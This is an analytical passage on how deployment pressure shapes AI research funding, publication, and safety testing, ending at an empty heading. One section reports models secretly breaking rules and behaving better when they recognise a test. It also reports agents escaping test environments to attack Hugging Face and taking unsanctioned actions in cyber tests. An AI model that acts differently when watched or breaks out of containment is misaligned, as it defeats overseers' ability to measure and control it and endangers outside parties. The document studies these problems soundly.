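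ARIA planned to pay some teams to develop the mathematics and software, and others to apply the results. A single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million for the machine learning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for this award by 1 October. Applications were to be 30 to 50 pages long and include evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if the team won. ARIA also wanted evidence that good researchers had agreed to join, ideally in writing. It had earlier funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but anyone could apply.

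ARIA stopped the selection close to the deadline. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, which ARIA published on 28 November 2025, programme director David Dalrymple said he had told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of the colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

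Dalrymple's reason was that general AI systems were improving faster than he had expected. Every leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he had forecast, and METR's measurements had shown the same thing. He now thought many of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, so a dedicated team would add much less than he had hoped.

ARIA had partly anticipated that general progress in AI might overtake some of the applicants' work. In its call for proposals, it asked them to predict how their measures of progress would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI, and to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do. The applicants therefore knew about this risk, but they could reasonably have expected ARIA to consider it when comparing their proposals.

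Later evidence gives Dalrymple's forecast some support. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The result suggests that a team starting in early 2026 would have been competing with rapidly improving tools. It doesn't show that the cancelled work would have been redundant, because rebuilding software is a different skill from proving that it is safe.

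#### Was this pressure for deployment?

Faster progress can make a funder abandon a slow project even if the funder remains very patient. In the model of Budish and colleagues, the discount factor includes the risk that something better will replace a product. If there is a 10% chance each year that other people's work will make a two-year project obsolete, the project has an 81% chance of still being useful when it is delivered. If the yearly chance is 50%, this falls to 25%.

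By this reasoning, "pressure for deployment" is a poor description of the cancellation itself. Dalrymple doesn't mention any demand from ministers or investors for a product, and the original plan already required the application teams to deliver deployable products or real pilot projects by the end of 2027. However, the evidence comes from the people who made the decision, and they had little reason to publicise any outside pressure.

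The description fits the new plan better. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI might change society sooner than he had once thought, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner. He also favoured information technology because developers get feedback faster there than in physical systems. His leading example was a firewall mathematically proven secure, which could protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet.

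Ammann, who took over as programme director, moved the £18 million to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. The original programme had hoped to build an international consensus that powerful AI should be used only through systems that check its work. Ammann says another reason for the change was that ARIA had come to think timely agreement was less likely, so it decided to concentrate on making society more resilient instead.

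ARIA now asks for results on a much shorter cycle. In the latest call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes teams that will work in eight-week sprints to build "production-grade" software components, while a separate team tries to break them. Applicants need a credible route to real-world use. But the pressure for early use has changed the theoretical work less than the applied work. The programme still pays for theory with no immediate product, including an attempt to create a common mathematical language for systems as different as computer chips and epidemics.

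#### What the cancellation cost

The applicants lost the time they had spent on their proposals, as unsuccessful applicants always do, but also the chance to have them judged. Pledges of outside money depended on ARIA's award, so a team that had persuaded other funders to promise £3.6 million would have had to persuade them again for a different project. The teams that ARIA had paid to prepare were better protected than those that had paid for their own preparation.

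Cancellations may also affect later programmes, because a funder that can change its mind within days will find it harder to convince researchers that it will keep the long-term commitments Manso recommends. But ARIA stopped before anyone had hired staff or signed a two-year contract. If Dalrymple already expected to reject every applicant, continuing for another two months would have wasted more of their time.

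The larger loss may be the organisation that the winner would have created. Nine of the application's 14 main questions were about how the organisation would be run, and applicants could use up to 40 of their 50 pages to answer them. ARIA wanted a UK non-profit with excellent security and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about its AI served humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security themselves.

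Faster AI progress weakens the case for paying that organisation to do the technical work, but it does not create such a board. If ARIA relies on the leading companies to develop the same abilities, it will depend on organisations it had considered unsuitable to host the research.

ARIA wants AI to produce software along with a proof that the software meets a written specification. A small, trusted program can check the proof, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote it or the company that trained the AI. This would reduce the need for a specially governed supplier of proofs. It would not settle who controls the most powerful systems or what else they are used for, which was part of the reason for wanting a new kind of organisation.

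The new approach may also produce better evidence than an ordinary coding benchmark. A valid proof covers every case within its assumptions, not only those someone thought to test, so it is much harder to game. Encouragingly, software with proofs of this kind withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, in an earlier DARPA programme. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple gave his interview.

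A valid proof can still be beside the point if the specification leaves something out. The firewall might block every attack described in the specification but fail against one its writers had not imagined. Ammann recognises that people will have to examine the specifications and assumptions more carefully as AI takes over writing proofs. The attacking team helps because it doesn't have to accept the writers' view of what an attack looks like.

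The programme ends in December 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come later, from people outside it. ARIA will therefore have to judge most of the work by demonstrations, even though the programme has moved closer to field use.

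## What AI companies choose to study: publication counts, interviews and staff accounts

AI companies choose their research topics in private. To learn which topics they favour, outsiders can count the papers that companies fund or write, interview people who work on AI, or rely on what staff tell journalists. Public agencies are easier to study because they publish their calls for proposals, which outsiders can compare with what the agencies got.

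### Papers funded by technology companies

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences from 1998 to 2022. They identified funders from the acknowledgements, so an in-house company paper with no acknowledgements would count as unfunded. On this measure, industry funded 0.6% of papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that the share fell after 2020 because companies had begun to bypass conferences. Meta and OpenAI, for example, described LLaMA and GPT-4 only in reports they released themselves.

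| Funder | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None named | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The typical industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as one with public or non-profit money. This doesn't show that company money improves research, because companies can pick researchers who are already well known, and they release tools that other people then cite, such as Meta's PyTorch software. The correlation between funding and citations is also weak, at 0.133. Funding therefore accounts for 1.8% of the variation in citations (the square of the correlation), not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas report.

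Their best-known comparison is less reliable than the medians. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers have a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from a five-year period have at least 570 citations each. This index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers. If it grows with the square root, a common approximation, a group with 5.2 times as many equally well-cited papers would score about 5% instead of 12%. Differences in group size could therefore explain most of the gap between industry and other funders.

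Gnewuch and Ruas also call industry-funded research insular, because it cites other industry-funded papers 2% more than average. But papers with other funding and unfunded papers each cite their own group even further above average. Industry-funded papers cite slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and 5.03 for unfunded papers. A difference of three months at most is weak evidence that companies neglect older ideas.

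The differences in subject are small too. Ten fields received 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers, compared with 75% and 72% for the other groups, and publicly funded papers leaned more towards theory. The study shows that company-funded papers get a lot of attention, but it doesn't show that companies demand quick results. Its data also end before ChatGPT had much effect on what companies were competing to build.

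### Few papers on harm in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, cover a later period and examine the papers' topics more closely. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used a language model to identify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They divided credit for joint papers by the authors' affiliations, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

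By this method, companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. But the companies concentrated on work done before release, such as training models to behave as intended and testing them. Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words linked to risky uses, such as "clinician", "phishing" and "persuasion".

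| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched any of these subjects. At the universities' rate, companies would have written about 26 more such papers in just over five years.

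The mix of subjects is stronger evidence of incentives. For every thousand generative AI papers, companies wrote about 16 on accuracy and 5 on misinformation, while universities wrote 8 and 15. A model that invents facts is a worse product, so a company that studies the problem also improves what it sells. It has less to gain from publishing evidence that its chatbot spreads falsehoods or keeps people talking for too long. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or attachment to chatbots, even though the chatbot company Character.ai was already facing lawsuits over both.

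Commercial pressure can therefore make a company care a great deal about deployment but avoid studying the harm it causes. Testing a product before release may improve it, whereas publishing a study of harm after release may help a regulator or someone suing the company. Strauss and colleagues think this is one reason for the gap. They also blame the belief that the main danger will come from powerful future models acting on their own, which draws attention away from how people use current ones.

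The numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because a word search shows what subject a paper mentions, not whether it studies systems in use. It would count a test of a model on stored questions from clinicians, but miss a study of real conversations if the paper used none of the search terms. Strauss and colleagues also asked two language models to sort the papers on testing. The models classified roughly 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with systems in use, with little difference between companies and universities. Universities have no sales to protect, but they may write few such papers because they have little access to records of how people use AI products.

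### Research that companies do not publish

A low publication count can mean that a company didn't do the research or that it kept the results to itself. If a company doubled its research but halved the share it published, its count would not change. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies generally bind their researchers with non-disclosure agreements and require approval before publication. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published papers declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The laboratory was moving from pure research towards building the Gemini models and may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons.

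Some of the unpublished research concerns harm. Four Meta employees alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual reality products, and gave the US Congress internal documents to support this. They said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

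Bak-Coleman and colleagues believe that leaks like this point to much more hidden research. That is plausible, because a company running an online product routinely collects data about its users and so has many chances to notice harm. But employees tend to leak the most alarming documents, so leaks can't show how often companies find serious harm or what share of it they conceal.

Companies can also mislead people by choosing which results to publish. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts during a rise in hate speech in 2020. Hate speech rose and then fell on every platform in that period, so some of the decline might have happened without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook reports a measure against hate speech that failed. If a company tries ten useless measures, each with a 5% chance of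 appearing to work by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to work. People who read only about that one can't tell that the others failed.

These examples come from social media and virtual reality, but AI companies have similar control over their data and their employees. Publication counts are therefore better evidence of what companies want the public to know than of what they study.

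### Careful work under product deadlines

Interviews can uncover work that never led to a paper. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Responsible AI, as they use the term, includes fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants. More than 120 reported that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

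Product teams usually set the timetable and the budget, so people checking a system for bias had to fit their work into whatever time was left, and some could do only a superficial check. Managers often resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees chose better-supported projects, while others worried that their tests and documentation were becoming a formality. Startups found it especially hard to make time for such work because they were struggling to survive. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that careful work will suffer in this way because care is much harder to measure than a launch date.

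Deng and colleagues also found considerable progress. In the earlier studies, fairness testing often depended on individual volunteers or began only after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, researchers have more often described regular procedures, specialised jobs and attention to bias early in a project. Some companies now include documentation in employees' performance targets, which encourages them to keep doing this tedious work. A researcher who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023 found that they thought the industry now took AI ethics more seriously, though their opinions don't show that products became safer.

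Commercial pressure sometimes encouraged careful work. In two of the studies, work on explaining a system's decisions gained support inside companies once customers asked for it. Employees could also cite regulation to argue that the company needed careful work to sell the product. Customer demand is less reliable for hiring software, because the employer buys the system but a biased decision harms the rejected applicant.

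The 120 studies do not show that three-quarters of companies neglect this work, because researchers often interviewed the people responsible for it and asked about obstacles, and few employees in any job say they have enough time and money. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, not generative AI. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, though that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate companies' failings. The repeated accounts of how deadlines limit the work are stronger evidence than the number of studies that mention the problem.

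### Why university projects stop before deployment

Universities don't have product deadlines, but their incentives discourage work on systems in use. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025 for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*. Most worked at universities, on projects meant to help people such as poor farmers or families facing eviction. Majumdar and colleagues cite an estimate that 72% of such projects never get past research and development.

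Several interviewees blamed the pressure to publish. A doctoral student might spend months on the engineering needed to deploy a system, with no clear prospect of a paper, while other students published three papers a year. One researcher admitted having to "smuggle" fieldwork into papers that were officially about new methods, and putting a lot of effort into technical improvements that weren't very useful. One of the people who wrote the study had added trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers.

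Another interviewee thought that the organisation they were helping might not have used their methods at all if they had worried only about novelty. In this case, a funder who insisted on a system that people used could make the research better. The funder would need to pay for the engineering and accept fewer papers, since otherwise the researchers would have to build the system and still publish as much as before.

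Such a funder would not remove every obstacle. The charities and public bodies that were supposed to use these systems often had little money or staff to spare. The interviewees had all published work in the field, so the sample left out people who had given up, and those who remained had an interest in persuading universities to value this work more. Majumdar and colleagues share that interest, and drew on five of their own projects as well as 33 described by interviewees.

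Universities usually reward intermediate results, such as a new method that does well on existing datasets. Removing commercial pressure from AI research would therefore not be enough to produce more studies of how people use AI in practice, or of the harm that use causes.

### Computing time at OpenAI

Staff accounts are the main public evidence of how leading AI companies divide their computing time. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times in February 2026, ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT.

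OpenAI researchers have to ask senior managers for computing "credits" before they can start a project. According to several people close to the company, managers often refused credits to researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too few to find out whether an idea worked. Teams working on images and video also felt neglected, and one person said that OpenAI had closed other projects unrelated to language models.

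OpenAI was under pressure to earn enough revenue to justify its $500 billion valuation, and Google's Gemini 3 had beaten its models on independent benchmarks. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. A former employee said companies were racing to have the best model every quarter, which made it safer to concentrate on what they already did well.

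Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term work. He said foundational research, including hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves, still received most of the company's computing and investment. He also argued that deployment improves research by providing faster feedback and encouraging rigour.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose OpenAI spent 60% of its computing time on foundational research, and nearly all of that on language models. Chen would be right that long-term research received most of the computing time, but a researcher with a different approach would still struggle to get any. The disagreement is partly about whether improving the kind of model that runs ChatGPT counts as foundational research. Neither Chen nor the employees gave a breakdown that would settle it.

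Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate commercial pressure from scientific judgement. Tworek led the company's work on models that reason, and wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said the company's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and computing time. He left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there.

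But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also disagreed with Tworek's approach and considered the company's existing language models more promising, according to people familiar with the dispute. Even a laboratory with no customers would have had to choose between the two approaches. Commercial pressure may have left less computing time for ideas that Pachocki doubted, but the available accounts don't show that OpenAI would have chosen Tworek's approach without that pressure.

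The report's two other departures had more to do with how OpenAI studied the effects of its products. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, moved to Anthropic. Two people familiar with her decision said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment. Strauss and colleagues had found no papers on this subject in their earlier sample, so a publication count could miss work on harm like hers. Economist Tom Cunningham left after suggesting that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

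Some investors apparently care less about research leadership than OpenAI's managers do. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, said people were wrong to focus on whether the company had the best model. She thought its hundreds of millions of users gave it a more durable advantage. If other investors agree, they will reward OpenAI for keeping those users, although retention reflects real use and isn't evidence that ChatGPT is good for them.

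### Meta and the Llama 4 benchmarks

Yann LeCun founded FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group, and became one of the best-known critics of the industry's reliance on language models. Fortune reported in November 2025 that he planned to leave Meta and start his own company (Smith, 2025). LeCun later told the Financial Times that researchers had produced many good ideas but that Meta's product teams chose safe, proven ones, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

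In June 2025, Meta also hired Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. Wang took charge of a new laboratory for Meta's most advanced models and technically became LeCun's boss. LeCun complained that the people Meta was recruiting were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning committed to large language models. He considers such models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, so this dispute, like Tworek's, was about science as well as products.

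LeCun also said that the benchmark results for Llama 4, the language model Meta released in April 2025, were "fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is misleading because customers can't get all the published scores from one model. If a company trains three versions, and each scores 90 on a different test and 70 on the other two, it can publish a score of 90 on all three tests even though each version averages only about 77.

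ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, publicly denied a different accusation, that the company had trained the models on test sets. Doing that would have given them the questions in advance. Using a special version of a model for each test can raise scores without training on the test questions.

Meta was fairly open about entering a version of Llama 4 designed for chat on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental" and that the site did not specifically ban customised models. Meta said it experimented with many versions. But the label gave no warning that the downloadable model might perform differently. A year later, Fortune (2026)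 wrote that Meta had admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

LeCun's word alone would be weak evidence, because he was leaving to become executive chair of a competing company he was launching, and he had said he had barely been involved in Meta's language models since the first Llama. But Meta's own explanation supports his main point, that the model behind a published score was not always the model people could use. Whether that amounted to cheating is still disputed.

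The episode suggests that competition can lead a company to improve its benchmark results without improving its product. Fortune described Llama 4 as a widely criticised failure. None of the reports shows that an executive asked for higher scores whatever the method, so the role of pressure from above is inferred. According to LeCun, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was upset when he learned what had happened, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

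Anyone could download and use Llama 4, so outsiders quickly noticed that it didn't match Meta's claims, which helped to correct the misleading scores. The damage to Meta's credibility lasted longer. When Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune said its published scores made it competitive, but only if independent experts could confirm them. Another Fortune (2026) article still mentioned the Llama 4 accusations in July, when Meta released an updated model.

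### Investors who fund laboratories without products

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is working on models that learn from video and other data about the physical world. He expects early versions within a year but complete systems only several years later. Some investors have backed research with an even less certain schedule.

The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. He had left OpenAI after a conflict with Altman. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI's turn towards products had reportedly left his team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. SSI said it would not release anything until it had built superintelligence, AI that can outperform experts in nearly every field.

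In 2025, investors put about $2 billion into Safe Superintelligence at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September. The company had about 20 employees and no product, and its website contained little more than a 223-word mission statement. The investors seem to have relied mainly on the record of co-founder Ilya Sutskever and on what he told them privately.

Such an investment doesn't require unusual patience if the possible reward is large enough. Suppose investors want a return of 25% a year and expect to wait six years. A company worth $30 billion today would have to be worth $114 billion by then, on average across possible outcomes. If it had only a 10% chance of success and would otherwise be worthless, success would have to make it worth about $1.1 trillion. Some investors believe superintelligence would be worth far more than that.

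SSI has continued to attract money. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported on 27 July 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia had taken a substantial stake. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. By late August, SSI had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

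The Hebrew version of the article, Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and suggests that much of the money will probably return to Nvidia when SSI buys chips. Nvidia could therefore benefit from SSI's research even if SSI never sells a product, so its support does not necessarily show patience.

Other investors may be less willing to wait. Globes reports that some of SSI's backers are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, though it doesn't name a source. One investor, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, disclosed that SSI planned to launch its first language model by the end of August 2026. Unless SSI believed that this model was superintelligent, launching it would break the company's original promise about two years after it was founded.

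SSI may also be an example of how a famous enough scientist can find funding elsewhere for ideas that a large company turns down. Globes describes a model that keeps learning while people use it, which resembles the continual learning that Tworek wanted to study at OpenAI. Much of that description is experts' guesswork, so it is too early to say whether SSI has solved the problem.

This kind of funding is much less likely to help fill the gap that Strauss and colleagues identified. Investors may wait years for a technology that could earn them a trillion dollars, but they have little reason to pay for even a cheap study, finished within months, of whether chatbots harm lonely people, because they could not sell the answer.

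## Safety testing under a release schedule

A company that funds studies of harm has to finish them before release or accept that it will learn about some harms afterwards. It can usually tell that a system is useful long before it can tell that the system is safe, because usefulness shows in a large share of tasks and serious harm in very few. If managers set the release date as soon as they know the system works, they will still lack most of the evidence about rare harms.

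### How many tasks it takes

Suppose an old system completes 50% of its tasks and a new one completes 60%. The developer gives each system *n* tasks and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the developer needs about 385 tasks for each system.

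Now suppose the developer wants to show that a serious harm occurs less than once in 100,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly that, so that *p* is 0.00001, each task would pass without harm with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent tasks would all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out a rate this high with 95% confidence once a clean run would be a coincidence of 5% or less:

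(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Testing whether the new system meets the safety limit takes 299,572 tasks, nearly 400 times as many as the comparison of success rates needs in total. If people can run and check 1,000 tasks a day, the developer knows within a day that the new system is better, but needs about ten months to finish the safety test.

Even 300,000 tasks is a minimum, because it is enough only if none of them causes harm. If one does, the developer needs about 474,000 tasks to reach the same conclusion. A fairly safe system can also fail the test by bad luck. A system that causes harm once in 200,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without an incident.

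*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same equation to self-driving cars. Crashes in the US kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

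Traffic injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. A developer could use injuries as a proxy for deaths, but would have to assume that the cars cause the two in roughly the same proportion as human drivers. That assumption could be wrong if the software avoids most minor collisions but fails badly in a few unusual situations.

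RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until many of them are on the road. A funder can insist on deployment-relevant evidence of a system's usefulness at little risk to anyone, but getting such evidence of its safety means exposing people to a system that might hurt them. The rarer the harm, the more people must be exposed to measure it.

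Releasing an imperfect product is sometimes worthwhile. RAND argues that releasing imperfect self-driving cars may help them improve faster and save more lives overall, although a public backlash after early crashes could also stop the industry. The argument works for cars because human drivers kill about 32,000 Americans a year, so more people die if the release is delayed. The same can be true of cancer drugs, but it is seldom true of AI products.

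### Tests that stand in for use

Evaluators look for rare harms where they expect trouble, rather than running ordinary tasks until one occurs. For instance, they ask a chatbot for help with a crime, or give an agent the chance to delete files it should leave alone. Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 ordinary tasks, and all of it comes from 1% of tasks that the evaluators can identify in advance. Within that 1%, the rate is one in 1,000, so 3,000 tasks without a harm are enough to rule out a rate that high, compared with 300,000 if they tested on ordinary tasks.

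The saving depends on guessing correctly where the harm is. If half of the harm comes from situations that nobody thought to include, the evaluators will miss that half however often they repeat their 3,000 tasks. Passing the test is also only an intermediate result, since the system may behave differently in real situations.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training meant to stop language models from secretly breaking rules. Covert rule-breaking fell sharply in their tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and recognising a test made them behave better. OpenAI and Apollo could not rule out that this accounted for part of the improvement.

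A safety test that looks large enough can still miss harmful behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 of the targeted tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 of them without causing harm. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, its rate of harm under test falls to one in 10,000 and its chance of passing rises to 74%, while its rate of harm in use stays the same. Medicine rarely has this problem, because a tumour responds to a drug in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

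Testers can make tests harder to tell from real work by giving the model working tools, plausible files and perhaps an internet connection, but this realism also makes it easier for a failure to affect people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Other organisations have had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions that Anthropic and Meta each reported models getting out of internal test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts are a poor guide to which model is more dangerous without the number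 of runs for each.

Evaluators can reduce the conflict between realism and containment by building a convincing imitation of the outside world and sealing it off properly, but both take time. A tight schedule therefore tends to favour either an artificial test that the model may recognise as one or a realistic test with weak containment. In the second case, people who never agreed to take part in the test bear some of its risk.

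### A test car in Tempe

Companies developing self-driving cars had already faced this problem, because they tested unfinished systems on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most authoritative account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

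The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it did not use her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its human operators to expect this.

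The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking by one second in case of a false alarm. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, which was no longer possible.

The design relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time.

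Uber had already removed two other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's own. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In September and October 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The company told investigators that this allowed it to put more cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made recording unusual events, the second operator's job, simple enough for one person to handle both roles. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the remaining operator's workload and removed a layer of protection.

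Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Its self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, but none worked solely on assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors too. The NTSB made no finding about a launch date.

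#### Did a deadline contribute?

The evidence about deadlines comes from the press. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) relays a New York Times report that Uber planned to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by December. Some employees had objected to removing the second operator. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to visit in April. According to Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, the cars were struggling to meet internal goals, and staff were anxious to impress him with a test ride.

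Seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit alleged to Business Insider that its leaders were preoccupied with giving Khosrowshahi a pleasant ride, and that this may have been part of the reason for disabling the car's ability to stop itself. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) relies on a leaked email warning senior managers that the cars were having frequent accidents.

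The NTSB gave a technical explanation for the delayed braking, saying that a short delay could be reasonable because experimental software raises false alarms. This is compatible with the employees' account, because a car that brakes hard for false alarms is also unpleasant to ride in. But the claim about pleasing the chief executive depends on insiders' beliefs about their colleagues' motives, so it is much weaker evidence than the car's recordings.

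Uber's removal of the second operator is the better example of pressure for results. The company said it wanted more cars on the road, and Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change helped it double the miles it could log with the same two people. Miles are easy to count, but measuring an operator's attention requires someone to watch the recordings. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, testing was the measured task, so the push to collect more test evidence made the testing itself more dangerous.

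Uber's test driving was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. Driving that far without a death rules out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above about one per 187,000 miles. The US average is about one per 92 million miles.

Both DARPA's fighter tests and Uber's road tests relied on a person who could take over. A pilot in a dogfight has a strong reason to pay attention, but Uber's operator had driven the same loop more than 70 times. As software improves, the person watching it has less to do and becomes more likely to stop watching, so this safeguard can weaken even as test results improve.

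Khosrowshahi later told staff that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. Uber resumed road tests nine months after the crash, with two operators in each car and live monitoring of their attention. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radar to prevent interference. This safeguard required time to make the two radars work together, but it didn't require better AI.

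### Testing times at OpenAI

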